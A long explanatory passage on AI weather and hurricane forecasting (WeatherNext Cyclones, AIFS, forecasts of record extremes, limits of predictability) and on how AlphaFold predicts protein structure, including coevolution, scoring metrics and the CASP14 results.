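### The hurricane record

Official hurricane forecasts are a harder baseline to beat, because they come from specialists who can consult all the good models. The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast every six hours for each storm. After the season, its staff reconstruct where each storm went and how strong it was. The track error is the distance between the forecast and reconstructed positions, and the intensity error is the difference in maximum sustained wind.

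In the Atlantic in 2025, official forecasts of storm tracks were off by an average of 20 nautical miles (37 km) at 12 hours and 162 nautical miles (300 km) at five days, according to *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). These errors were smaller than the average for the previous five years at every range. The official forecasts were also more accurate than every model except the average of Google DeepMind's ensemble, which was slightly more accurate from 12 to 72 hours. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's model did especially well from two to five days ahead.

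Press accounts made stronger claims. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that DeepMind's model predicted hurricane tracks more accurately than the official forecast at nearly every range, and intensity at most ranges. TechSpot reported a preliminary comparison by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami, in which the model's five-day track error averaged 165 nautical miles, against 360 for the main US physics-based model, the GFS. The GFS was a weak baseline, though, because it had its worst hurricane season in over two decades. The official five-day error of 162 nautical miles was about the same as DeepMind's, but the samples differ slightly.

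The official forecast is also not fully independent of DeepMind's model. In 2025 the center's forecasters used AI models in real time for the first time, so some of their accuracy may have come from it. Four days before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica that October, the official forecast predicted a major hurricane over the west of the island, with a track error of only 11 nautical miles, according to slides from NOAA, the center's parent agency. DeepMind's model did as well or slightly better and beat every other individual model by a wide margin, while the GFS predicted that the storm would turn away before reaching the island. Google DeepMind says its model helped the center forecast the storm's rapid strengthening.

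*Nature* published the paper on this model, WeatherNext Cyclones, in August 2026. As Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) explains, forecasters used to need two kinds of model. Global models best predict the large air currents that steer a storm, but its strength depends on small processes around its core, which required regional models with very fine grids. WeatherNext Cyclones predicts track, strength and the extent of the winds together, on a relatively coarse 28 km grid. It was trained on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and a database of nearly 5,000 past storms with experts' estimates of their positions and winds. The database fills a gap in the reanalysis data, because ERA5's grid is too coarse to show a hurricane's true strength.

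On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model gave more than a day of extra lead time on average, with three-day forecasts about as accurate as earlier models' two-day ones. Google DeepMind says such a gain would normally take a decade. The model's typical three-day errors were around 100 km in position and 11 knots (20 km/h) in wind speed. A smaller version with a 111 km grid also performs well, though Google DeepMind says nobody yet fully understands how such coarse data can support accurate forecasts of storm strength.

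The 2026 hurricane season was another live test of AI forecasts, which is stronger evidence than tests on past storms. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by 6 September the five-day track errors of DeepMind's model were as much as 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. At 2025's average Atlantic error, that is about 50 nautical miles. On intensity, the model only matched the official forecast. The most accurate intensity forecasts came from HCCA, a system that blends several models and corrects for their known biases. Hurricane Isaias followed the same pattern in October. According to Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, DeepMind's model pointed to the Florida Panhandle from the start, when conventional models favoured Louisiana, but the official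 forecast was better on the storm's strength.

The evaluation is not entirely independent of the model's developers. Cangialosi and Martinez, who helped write the hurricane center's verification report, also co-wrote the *Nature* paper, as did James Franklin, the retired branch chief who compiled the 2026 figures. But there is little room for favouritism, because the scoring rules are older than the model and the official forecasts were public before the storms arrived.

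### Repairing AIFS's weak storms

ECMWF's model, AIFS, tracked hurricanes very well in 2025, but its intensity forecasts were no better than a baseline that uses only the behaviour of past storms and the current storm's recent trend. Its grid is too coarse to resolve a hurricane's core, and training it to minimise squared error smooths out the strongest winds.

*Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, August 2026) describes a way to correct AIFS forecasts of storm strength without changing AIFS itself. A second, much smaller learned system uses the AIFS forecast, including the wind, temperature and humidity around the storm, to predict the error in the forecast strength. The team trained it on storms from 2016 to 2024 and tested it on storms from 2025, which they had kept out of training. On the 2025 storms, the correction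 cut the average bias from almost 29 knots too weak to about 2. The typical error fell to around 11 knots, statistically indistinguishable from that of Google's model.

Rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots within a day, is the most dangerous case because it leaves people little time to prepare. In these cases, the correction reduced AIFS's error from around 70 knots to 23. Because the correction uses only the AIFS forecast, that forecast must have contained much information about the storm's strength, even though its wind speeds were far too low.

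The correction worked on past storms but had not yet run as a real-time service in August. It applied only to the single forecast, so Lowry advised continued caution about the ensemble's forecasts of hurricane strength for the rest of the season. Every system, including the corrected one, still underestimates the peak intensity of some storms that strengthen quickly.

### What forecasters still add

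A model's predicted landfall for a hurricane may shift a long way from one run to the next. Someone deciding whether to evacuate a city needs a forecast that changes only when there is good reason, so the center's staff adjust theirs gradually, even though this makes it somewhat less accurate. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors than the official forecast, but at first its predictions changed far more from one forecast to the next. However, ECMWF's advisory committee found that learned models' forecasts changed less from run to run than physics-based ones.

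Forecasters also choose which models to trust for a given storm, and turn a track and a wind speed into warnings about surge, flooding and wind at particular places. In 2025 they predicted rapid intensification better than the models did in both oceans. Local 10 reports that DeepMind's ensemble was the best model at predicting it two to three days ahead, but struggled closer to the event. McNoldy told Meszaros that relying on the model makes meteorologists a little uncomfortable, because they like to know why an answer is right.

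### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

A model that learns from past weather might fail when the weather is more extreme than any in its training data. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a 2026 study and concluded that learned models predict record heat, cold and wind less well than ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Two later papers argue that much of this result comes from how the comparison was set up.

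Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, reran the contest for 2022 with three learned models and counted a record whenever the weather passed the extreme for that place and month in 1979–2017. For record heat over land, they found:

| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one that occurred |
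|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF high-resolution (physics-based) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora (Microsoft) | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather (Huawei) | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

The physics-based model catches more records partly because it forecasts so many. Zhang and colleagues scored only the cases where a record occurred, so false alarms didn't count against a model. Under that scoring, a forecaster could do well by predicting extreme heat every day. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

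Other scores count false alarms too, but they have their own problems. For example, if the record is 40 °C, one score that Biegert and colleagues tried gives a penalty of 1 point for forecasting 39 °C on a day that reaches 41 °C, but 3 points for forecasting 41 °C on a day that reaches 39 °C. This favors the learned models, which tend to forecast less extreme temperatures, and Aurora generally scored best. But in a heatwave, a missed warning may do more harm than a false one.

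Biegert and colleagues also corrected each model's forecasts for its tendency to run too high or too low, to see how much information they contained. The differences between models then mostly disappeared, though Pangu-Weather still did worse. An earlier paper from the same group, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), rated GraphCast and another learned model, FuXi, as the most informative in most settings. Users who don't make this correction still get the raw forecasts, which were poor for wind. Aurora missed 90% of wind records, against 62% for the physics-based model.

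Those were all single forecasts, which blur when the outcome is uncertain. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) instead compared ensembles, testing GenCast and WeatherNext 2 against the IFS ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45% of heat records were hotter than all 50 forecasts in the IFS ensemble. The figure was 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21% for GenCast. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded all 50 IFS forecasts made 12 hours earlier, while the AI ensembles, especially GenCast, had shown a substantial chance of temperatures close to it.

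WeatherNext 2 predicted about as many record-breaking events as occurred, whereas such events were 48% more frequent than the IFS ensemble predicted. The learned models therefore did not achieve their results by overpredicting records.

The size of the lead is less certain than its direction. When Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, the learned ensembles missed 50 to 52% of records and the IFS missed 62 to 63%, a much narrower gap. Against ERA5, the ranking depended on the score and the time of day. ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis also differ on which records occurred. Each contains more than 600,000 cases for 2022, counted by grid point and hour, but only about 317,000 appear in both. A simple statistical correction reduced the IFS's misses to the learned models' level, but the corrected IFS still did worse on scores that also count false alarms.

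The study covers one year and one variable, and ECMWF has since moved its ensemble to a finer grid. Still, the study's results answer the original concern fairly well for heat. Nobody has yet tested ensembles as thoroughly on record wind or rain.

### Do learned models miss the butterfly effect?

Small errors in a forecast's starting state grow until they ruin the forecast. This is called the butterfly effect. In physics-based models, the smallest errors grow fastest, which is usually thought to limit useful forecasts to about two weeks, no matter how good the observations are. But in the AI model Pangu-Weather, errors double about once a day regardless of their size.

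If errors always double in a day, each halving of the starting error adds a day to the forecast, and there is in principle no limit to how far ahead we could forecast. But if smaller errors grow faster, each halving adds less than the one before. For example, if the first adds a day, the next half a day, the next a quarter, and so on, the total never exceeds two days.

So the learned model seems to have the wrong physics, even though its forecasts are good. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) traces part of the discrepancy to the length of the model's time step. In the version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward 24 hours at a time, small errors grow slowly. In a version with one-hour steps, they grow fast and at a rate that depends on their size, much as in a physics-based model, but the forecasts are worse. The paper doesn't claim that this is the real butterfly effect.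 It also notes that most of what scientists believe about how tiny errors grow comes from physics-based models, which have faults too, so a disagreement doesn't by itself prove the learned model wrong.

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) goes further and suggests that large-scale errors may be the main limit on forecasts. It reports that GraphCast could make skilful forecasts more than 30 days ahead from specially adjusted starting states. But finding those adjustments requires knowing what the weather did later, so the method cannot produce a real forecast. Pangu-Weather improved far less when started from the same states, which suggests that many of the adjustments had only cancelled GraphCast's own errors.

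Probabilistic models partly share this problem. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) cites a test in which GenCast's errors grew too slowly at the largest and smallest scales. This may matter little for daily forecasting, because such models do not depend on tiny starting differences to produce a realistic spread of forecasts. It matters more to researchers who want to use a learned model as a stand-in for the atmosphere, for example to estimate how much additional satellites would improve forecasts.

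### Beyond two weeks

Forecasters can't predict which day it will rain more than two weeks ahead, so they try to predict whether a whole week is likely to be warmer or wetter than usual. ECMWF's physics-based forecasts for week two have been improving outside the tropics, but the trend for weeks three and four is only marginally significant, and forecasts of warm summer and cold winter spells show no robust gain. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls this a very challenging timescale.

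Learned models have no record beyond 15 days comparable to their results at one to 15 days. ECMWF is developing a version of AIFS for this longer range, AIFS-SUBS. It also runs a public contest, the AI Weather Quest, in which teams submit forecasts for weeks three and four before the weather happens. Live testing is especially valuable at this range because the signal is faint and four decades of reanalysis contain only about 40 winters, so a model can easily fit past cases by chance.

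### Weather is not climate

A weather forecast predicts what the atmosphere will do next from its state today. A climate projection describes the typical weather of a future decade, including how often extremes occur, for an assumed amount of greenhouse gas, and it depends very little on today's weather. Success at forecasting is therefore weak evidence of success at projection, where there are three reasons to expect difficulty.

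Small biases in a weather model add up over long simulations. Suppose a model that moves in six-hour steps wrongly warms the world by 0.0001 °C at each step. After ten days, or 40 steps, the error is 0.004 °C, too small for a forecaster to notice. After fifty years, or about 73,000 steps, it would reach 7.3 °C if nothing offset the bias.

A model may also leave out the cause of climate change. GraphCast, for example, has no input for carbon dioxide. It can forecast next week's weather in a warmer world fairly well because the analysis it starts from is already warmer, but it cannot calculate how much warming a further rise in carbon dioxide would cause.

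The future climate also lies outside the training data. The 2022 heat records give only some reassurance. They exceeded anything those places had seen in that month during 1979–2017, but a temperature that breaks the record in London is ordinary in Seville, and a network can apply what it learned there. It has no examples of a planet three degrees warmer to learn from. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out failures of this kind.

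Physics-based climate models use tuned approximations that might also fail in a warmer world, but their core equations will still hold. Unlike a weather forecast, a climate projection for 2075 can't be fully tested until 2075. A learned climate model would therefore need other evidence that it works, such as reproducing the warmer decades of the record after training only on the cooler ones.

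## How does AlphaFold find a protein's backbone?

A laboratory can check a predicted protein structure now by measuring the real one, which it can't do with a climate projection. Biologists have stored such measurements in a public archive since the 1970s, and the CASP contest scores predictions against new ones. The archive and the contest gave protein research roughly what analyses of past weather and daily forecast scores gave meteorology.

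### Proteins and how scientists measure them

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that a cell links together in the order a gene specifies. Biologists write each of the 20 standard kinds as a letter, so a protein's sequence is a string of letters, often several hundred long. They call each amino acid in the chain a residue.

Every residue adds the same few atoms to the backbone, the repeating chain that runs through the protein. These include a nitrogen, a carbon called the alpha carbon, and a second carbon that joins the residue to the next one. A side chain is attached to the alpha carbon and differs among the 20 kinds of residue. Some side chains carry an electric charge, some repel water, and some are bulky. These differences make the chain fold into a compact shape, sometimes within milliseconds.

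A protein's shape largely determines what it does. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a chemical reaction because it has a pocket that fits the right molecule. The residues that line the pocket may come from opposite ends of the chain, so the sequence alone doesn't show where the pocket is.

Scientists measure protein structures in three main ways. In X-ray crystallography, they grow a crystal of the protein and work out the positions of its atoms from how the crystal scatters X-rays. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) detects which atoms lie near each other in a dissolved protein. In cryo-electron microscopy, they freeze many copies of the protein and combine images of them. *AlphaFold* (2020), DeepMind's announcement of its results, describes finding a single structure as years of trial and error on equipment that costs millions of dollars.

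The finished structures go into the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the first open-access digital resource in biology, according to wwPDB's *2026 News* (2026). RCSB PDB (2026), its American branch, counted 251,806 entries on 1 April 2026. About 81% came from X-rays, 13% from electron microscopy and 6% from NMR. Sequences are far cheaper to obtain because a machine can read them from DNA. In 2020 the main public database had about 180 million protein sequences and the PDB about 170,000 structures, so biologists knew roughly a thousand sequences for every structure.

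### Copying a relative, or minimising energy

In 1972 the chemist Christian Anfinsen argued that a protein's sequence should fully determine its structure. If so, a computer could in principle work out the structure from the sequence.

In the more reliable early method, a modeller looked in the PDB for a relative of the target protein and used its backbone as a template. This works because related proteins keep nearly the same fold long after their sequences have diverged. As a rule of thumb, at least 25 to 30% of the residues should be identical, and the method can't be used if no relative's structure has been measured. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues recount in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that entrants in the first CASP contest, in 1994, found it hard to make a model that was closer to the truth than the template they had started from.

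The physics-based alternative assumes that a protein folds into its lowest-energy shape. A program guesses a shape, estimates its energy from the forces between atoms, and changes the shape to lower that energy. However, the energy formulas are only approximate, and the program can't try every possible shape. It easily gets stuck in a shape that every small change makes worse, even when a much better one exists. Weather modeling is easier in one respect because the model starts from a measured state and only has to calculate what happens next.

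Some programs, such as Rosetta, narrowed the search by assembling the protein from short fragments of known structures. Even so, by 2011 energy-based methods had succeeded only with proteins of fewer than about 80 residues, according to *Protein 3D Structure Computed from Evolutionary Sequence Variation* (Marks, Colwell and colleagues, 2011). At the first CASP, energy minimisation seemed only to make the models worse.

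### Contacts from evolution

A protein's relatives can offer clues even if nobody has measured any of their structures. Many proteins occur in thousands of species, each with a slightly different sequence. A multiple sequence alignment lists these sequences one above the other, so that each column shows the same position in every relative. Here is an invented alignment showing five positions from a longer protein:

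| Sequence | Position 12 | Position 30 | Position 47 | Position 61 | Position 88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G | K | L | S | E |
| 2 | G | E | L | T | K |
| 3 | G | K | I | S | E |
| 4 | G | E | I | S | K |
| 5 | G | K | L | T | E |
| 6 | G | E | L | S | K |

Position 12 never changes, so it may be essential, but it doesn't help identify contacts. Positions 30 and 88 change together. K stands for lysine, which has a positive charge, and E for glutamate, which has a negative one. If the two residues touch, their opposite charges hold them together. A mutation from K to E at position 30 would put two negative charges side by side and weaken the protein, but a second mutation from E to K at position 88 would restore the attraction. Biologists call such linked changes coevolution.

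A standard measure of the link between two columns is their mutual information:

MI = Σ *f*(*a*,*b*) × log₂ [*f*(*a*,*b*) / (*f*(*a*) × *f*(*b*))]

Here *f*(*a*) is the share of sequences with letter *a* in the first column, *f*(*b*) is the share with letter *b* in the second, and *f*(*a*,*b*) is the share with both. The sum runs over all combinations that occur. For positions 30 and 88, K with E makes up half of the sequences, whereas chance would give ½ × ½ = ¼. That contributes ½ × log₂ 2 = ½. E with K contributes the same, so the total is 1. For positions 30 and 47, K with L makes up a third, which is what chance would give (½ × ⅔). The other combinations also match chance, so the total is 0.

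Six sequences are weak evidence. Close relatives may also share letters just because they inherited them from the same ancestor. In *Direct-coupling analysis of residue co-evolution captures native contacts across many protein families*, Morcos, Pagnani and colleagues (2011) therefore gave less weight to sequences more than 80% identical to others.

There is a worse problem, which more data doesn't cure. Suppose position 88 also touches position 120, but positions 30 and 120 are far apart. In 200 sequences, the counts might be:

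| Position 88 | Position 30 | K at position 120 | E at position 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | K | 81 | 9 |
| E | E | 9 | 1 |
| K | K | 1 | 9 |
| K | E | 9 | 81 |

Positions 30 and 120 have the same letter in 81 + 1 + 1 + 81 = 164 sequences, or 82%, when chance would give 50%. They match this often only because both depend on position 88, though the pattern looks like a contact. In the first two rows, where position 88 has E, 90% of sequences have K at position 120, whether position 30 has K (81 of 90) or E (9 of 10). Once we know the letter at 88, the letter at 30 doesn't help us predict the letter at 120.

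A real protein has hundreds of positions, any of which could be the go-between. Direct coupling analysis deals with all of them at once by fitting one probability formula to the whole family:

P(sequence) = (1/*Z*) × exp[Σ *h*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ) + Σ *e*ᵢⱼ(*a*ᵢ,*a*ⱼ)]

The *h* terms describe how common each letter is at each position, the *e* terms describe direct links between pairs of positions, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The program looks for values of *h* and *e* that reproduce the letter frequencies in every column and every pair of columns. In the example, the links 30–88 and 88–120 already explain the match between 30 and 120, so the direct link 30–120 is zero.

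Morcos and colleagues compared the two approaches on part of a bacterial protein that recognises DNA. Of the 20 pairs with the highest mutual information, 13 were real contacts, compared with 19 of the top 20 from direct coupling. Across 131 protein families, 84% of the top 20 direct couplings were contacts. Some of the misses could be explained by how proteins assemble. In one protein that forms a ring of seven copies, three pairs that were far apart within a single copy touched between neighbouring copies.

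Marks and colleagues then used inferred contacts to fold 15 test proteins without any template. The backbones were typically off by 3 to 5 ångströms (Å) over most of the chain. An ångström is a tenth of a nanometre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. The backbones were accurate enough to recognise the fold but too rough for detailed chemistry. All 15 proteins also belonged to families with thousands of known sequences.

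### How to score a structure

To compare a model with a measured structure, a program lays one over the other and measures the distance *d* between each pair of matching alpha carbons. The root-mean-square distance is

RMSD = √[(*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*ₙ²) / *n*].

Squaring the errors gives large ones a lot of weight. If nine of ten atoms are off by 0.5 Å and the tenth, at a loose end of the chain, is off by 10 Å, the RMSD is √[(9 × 0.25 + 100) / 10], or about 3.2 Å, which makes a nearly perfect model look poor.

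CASP's main score, the global distance test, avoids this:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

P1, P2, P4 and P8 are the percentages of alpha carbons within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their true positions. A model with 60% within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å, 95% within 4 Å and 100% within 8 Å scores (60 + 80 + 95 + 100) / 4 = 83.75. The model with the loose end scores 90, because an atom 10 Å off lowers the score by the same amount as one 50 Å off.

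Lupas and colleagues give a rough guide to the scale. A score of about 20 is close to random, at 50 the overall fold is right, and above 80 the details are increasingly right too. They put the accuracy of an experiment at about 95, while CASP's organisers put it at about 90. Experiments score below 100 because two measurements of the same protein differ slightly.

### CASP and the first AlphaFold

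CASP began because claims of rapid progress in the early 1990s didn't hold up in practice. Some apparent successes may have been "postdictions" of structures the modellers already knew. CASP's organisers therefore collect sequences whose structures are about to be solved, or are solved but still secret. Entrants usually have three weeks to submit up to five models for each sequence. Independent assessors score the models without knowing who made them.

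Progress was slow for years on targets without a template, where only about 20% of the contacts that entrants predicted most confidently were real. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019) report in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* that this share rose to 47% in 2016, mainly because entrants had learned to remove indirect correlations. It reached 70% at CASP13 in 2018, when several groups used deep neural networks.

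DeepMind entered for the first time that year and had the most accurate results overall. The first AlphaFold used a network with 21 million parameters, trained on roughly 29,000 proteins, according to *Deep learning methods in protein structure prediction*. For each pair of residues, the network predicted a probability for each of a range of distances, rather than only whether they touched. A separate program turned these probabilities into an energy that was low at the likely distances, then adjusted the backbone to lower the total energy. Earlier methods had also minimised energy, but this energy was tailored to the one protein and learned from evolution, so it led much more reliably to the right fold.

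The best scores on the hardest targets rose from around 40 to over 60. A score at that level usually means that a model has the right fold but not the right details. AlphaFold had the best model for only about a third of the targets. Other groups were using similar ideas, so DeepMind's first entry was a large improvement on an existing approach.

The team started the next version almost from scratch. Jumper led the work, and the slides of his Nobel lecture, *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction* (2024), describe a period when the team deliberately left out evolutionary data to learn how to build physics into a network. In October 2018, the team tested a network that produced a structure directly. It scored about 2 GDT points below the first AlphaFold, which was close enough to suggest that the approach would work.

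### AlphaFold 2, step by step

AlphaFold 2 is a single network that predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from sequences. Training can therefore adjust every part of it to improve the final structure, whereas the first AlphaFold's network learned only to predict distances. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe the design in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*.

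AlphaFold first searches databases with billions of sequences for relatives of the target protein and aligns them. It also looks for measured structures of relatives, though it often does well without any. It then sets up two tables, in which each cell holds a list of numbers. The alignment representation has a row for each sequence and a column for each residue. The pair representation has a cell for every pair of residues, so a protein of 100 residues has 100 × 100 = 10,000 cells. The numbers in each of these cells come to represent how the two residues lie relative to each other.

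The tables then pass through the Evoformer, a network of 48 blocks. Each block updates both tables and passes information between them.

To move information from the alignment to the pairs, the network multiplies the numbers in any two columns, sequence by sequence, and adds up the results. The small alignment above shows why this detects coevolution. If K and L count as +1 and E and I as −1, the product for positions 30 and 88 is −1 in all six sequences, so the sum is −6. For positions 30 and 47, three products are +1 and three are −1, so the sum is 0. In AlphaFold 2, training determines the numbers for each residue, which can also depend on the residue's surroundings.

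Information also flows from the pair table back to the alignment. Within each sequence, the network calculates how much weight each residue should give to every other, using the pair table as one input. If the table already suggests that positions 30 and 88 are close, the network can give more weight to how they vary together. Earlier methods computed their correlations once and then discarded the alignment.

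The triangle updates work within the pair table. The distances between any three points limit one another. If residue A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C can be at most 11 Å apart, so if the estimate for A and C is 20 Å, at least one of the three estimates is wrong. To update the cell for A and C, the network therefore combines the cells for A–B and B–C, for every possible B. This layout doesn't enforce the distance rule, but it makes the rule easy to learn. It probably also helps with indirect correlations, since the network can use the cells for 30–88 and 88–120 to update the cell for 30–120.

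During training, the program also hides some letters in the alignment, and the network has to fill them in. If K at position 30 tends to occur with E at position 88, the network can use that pattern to guess a missing letter at position 88. The network thus learns coevolution without a formula such as mutual information.

The second part of the network, the structure module, uses the tables to compute the positions of the protein's atoms. It treats the backbone of each residue as a rigid triangle with a position and a direction. All the triangles begin at the same point, facing the same way. Over eight rounds, the module uses the pair table to move and turn each triangle, then predicts the angles of the side chains.

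The triangles can move independently, even if this temporarily breaks the chain. A real backbone stays connected, but allowing breaks lets the module correct one part of the protein without moving the rest. A later phase of training penalises broken bonds, and a short energy minimisation after the prediction repairs any that remain. The minimisation doesn't improve the accuracy.

**The loss.** Training needs a measure of error to reduce. A comparison of distances alone would not be enough, because a protein and its mirror image have exactly the same distances between atoms, and the mirror image of a real protein is wrong. Jumper and colleagues instead used the frame-aligned point error. Leaving out a scaling factor, it is

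FAPE = average over *k* and *i* of min(*c*, *d*ₖᵢ).

To find *d*ₖᵢ, the program lays the predicted triangle of residue *k* exactly over the true one, then measures how far atom *i* is from its true position. It does this for every pair of residue and atom, and caps each error at *c*, usually 10 Å. In a mirror image, an atom that should be to the left of residue *k* appears on its right, so the error is large.

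The cap matters for proteins with several parts. Suppose a predicted structure has two equal halves, each perfect in itself, but the second is 30 Å out of place. Measured from a residue in the first half, atoms in that half have no error, and the rest are off by 30 Å, which the cap cuts to 10. The average error is then 5 Å instead of 15, so one misplaced half doesn't outweigh everything the network got right.

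In a process called recycling, the network feeds its output back in as extra input and runs again, usually three times. To track its progress, Jumper and colleagues trained extra structure modules to read out a structure after each of the 48 blocks in all four passes, which gave 192 structures. With one bacterial transport protein, the network found the final structure within the first few blocks. With ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, it rearranged the pieces many times and needed nearly its full depth. There is no reason to think that a real protein folds through the same stages.

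AlphaFold 2 also estimates its accuracy at each residue, on a scale from 0 to 100. This estimate, called pLDDT, predicts a score called lDDT. A residue's real lDDT is based on its distances to all neighbours within 15 Å. It is the average of the percentages of those distances that the model reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. Because only nearby distances count, a high pLDDT doesn't mean that two distant parts of a protein are correctly placed relative to each other. A separate output estimates the accuracy of their relative placement.

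On 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data, the best-fitting line between the true score (lDDT) and AlphaFold's estimate of it (pLDDT) was lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17. For a chain with an average pLDDT of 90, this predicts a true score of about 89. The estimate is about right on average, but the correlation was 0.76, so individual chains can differ a good deal. A low pLDDT can also mean that part of the protein has no fixed shape.

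In his slides, Jumper says every part of AlphaFold's design mattered. Tests that removed one component at a time support this, since they showed that many components contributed.

### Physics or family history?

AlphaFold 2 still depends on an alignment of evolutionarily related sequences. Its accuracy drops sharply when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, but improves little beyond about 100. Earlier contact-prediction methods needed at least several hundred. Jumper and colleagues suspect that the network needs the alignment to find roughly the right fold, and can then refine that fold with little further help from the alignment.

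The blogger couteiral, who reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper, argues in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* that the AlphaFold models have mostly learned how proteins are related, not their physics. But the essay also notes that AlphaFold 2 often does well on proteins designed by people, which have no evolutionary relatives. One explanation is that the alignment narrows the search, while the structure module has learned to recognise a plausible fold, much as an energy formula is meant to. Designed proteins tend to have simple, regular folds, so the search is easy even without an alignment. If that is right, AlphaFold 2 has learned some physics but usually needs related sequences to get near the correct structure.

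### CASP14

In 2020, 97 research groups submitted more than 67,000 predictions to CASP14. The organisers had structures of 52 proteins and complexes, which they divided into 96 units for scoring. AlphaFold 2's median GDT_TS was 92.4 overall and 87.0 in the hardest class, where the PDB contained no detectable relative.

AlphaFold's median backbone error was 0.96 Å, against 2.8 Å for the next best method. Both figures leave out the 5% of residues that fit worst, which removes loose ends of the chain but sometimes real mistakes too. With every residue included, DeepMind put AlphaFold's average error at about 1.6 Å, still roughly the width of an atom.

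In the organisers' overview of CASP14, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) judged AlphaFold 2's predictions competitive with experiment for about two-thirds of the targets. Another group scored better on only four. AlphaFold 2's lead was not due to weak competition, since the other groups had also improved and automatic servers now did about as well as the best entries of 2018.

DeepMind's staff intervened by hand on a few targets, as Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) explain in *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14*. For one very long protein, the team predicted sections separately and used these as templates for the whole. Such interventions on three targets raised the average score by 1.14 points. But the team also reran every target on the automatic system as it stood at the end of the contest, and its top-ranked models scored within 0.01 points of those submitted. This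 rerun was not a blind test, since the system had improved during the contest, partly through what the team learned from those targets. Either difference is small compared with AlphaFold 2's lead.

Some of the remaining errors may have come from the experiments rather than from AlphaFold. In seven targets, the best models disagreed with the crystal structure in a few small regions. Of the 105 residues involved, 64 were close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal, which may have pushed them out of their natural position. For another target, measured by NMR, AlphaFold 2's model fitted the raw data better than the experimenters' structure did. A new analysis of the data produced a structure that scored 89 when compared with the prediction.

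Jumper and colleagues also tested AlphaFold 2 on a larger set than CASP14's relatively few targets. They used 3,144 protein chains that had entered the PDB after the training data ended and had no close relative in that data. The median error was 1.46 Å, again excluding the worst 5% of residues. Although this was the developers' own test, its result agrees with the blind one, especially since it scored whole chains, where one misplaced part greatly increases the error.

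John Moult, who co-founded CASP, said the problem was now solved for single protein chains. Lupas and colleagues agree for most proteins, if the task is to predict one fixed structure from a sequence. They dismiss as a matter of semantics the objection that a solution should also bring understanding. But they point out that a sequence also determines how the protein folds, moves and finds its partners, none of which AlphaFold 2 was built to predict.

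### What biologists do with the predictions

AlphaFold 2 had its first practical use during the contest, where it competed anonymously as group 427. Its scores were so high that one assessor thought the group must either be close to solving the problem or have cheated. Lupas's laboratory could test this with a receptor from the membrane of a single-celled organism. The laboratory had X-ray data from the receptor but had failed for almost a decade to work out the structure from them, so the group could not have seen the answer in advance.

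X-ray detectors record the strength of the scattered waves but not their phases, meaning how their peaks line up, and calculating the structure requires both. In molecular replacement, scientists estimate the phases from an existing model of the protein, then correct the model against the data. This works only if the model is accurate in detail. With AlphaFold 2's model, which had a GDT_TS of around 80, scientists solved the structure readily. The next best models scored around 55 and had the right overall fold, but too many local errors to be of much use.

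Other researchers soon made DeepMind's method work too. In July 2021, an academic team led from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, a similar system that drew on the ideas DeepMind had presented at CASP14. People outside DeepMind had had little time to use its code by then. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* reports accuracy approaching AlphaFold 2's, and rapid solutions to difficult X-ray and electron microscopy problems.

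DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code that same month and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, opened a free database of predictions. In 2022 the database grew from about a million structures to more than 200 million, covering nearly every protein sequence in the main public catalogue. The PDB had about 190,000 measured structures at the time. A biologist can now look up a predicted shape for most of the catalogued proteins in seconds, along with the pLDDT for each residue. RCSB PDB also offers the predictions on its site, beside the measured structures.

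Protein designers rely on the program more heavily. They can invent hundreds of sequences in an afternoon, but making and testing one may take months. Many therefore run each sequence through AlphaFold 2 first and keep only those it predicts will fold into the intended shape. One expert, couteiral, estimates that this raised the success rate of designs roughly tenfold within months.

In October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry to Hassabis and Jumper "for protein structure prediction" and the other half to Baker for computational protein design (Science News, *Work on protein structure and design wins the 2024 chemistry Nobel*, 2024).

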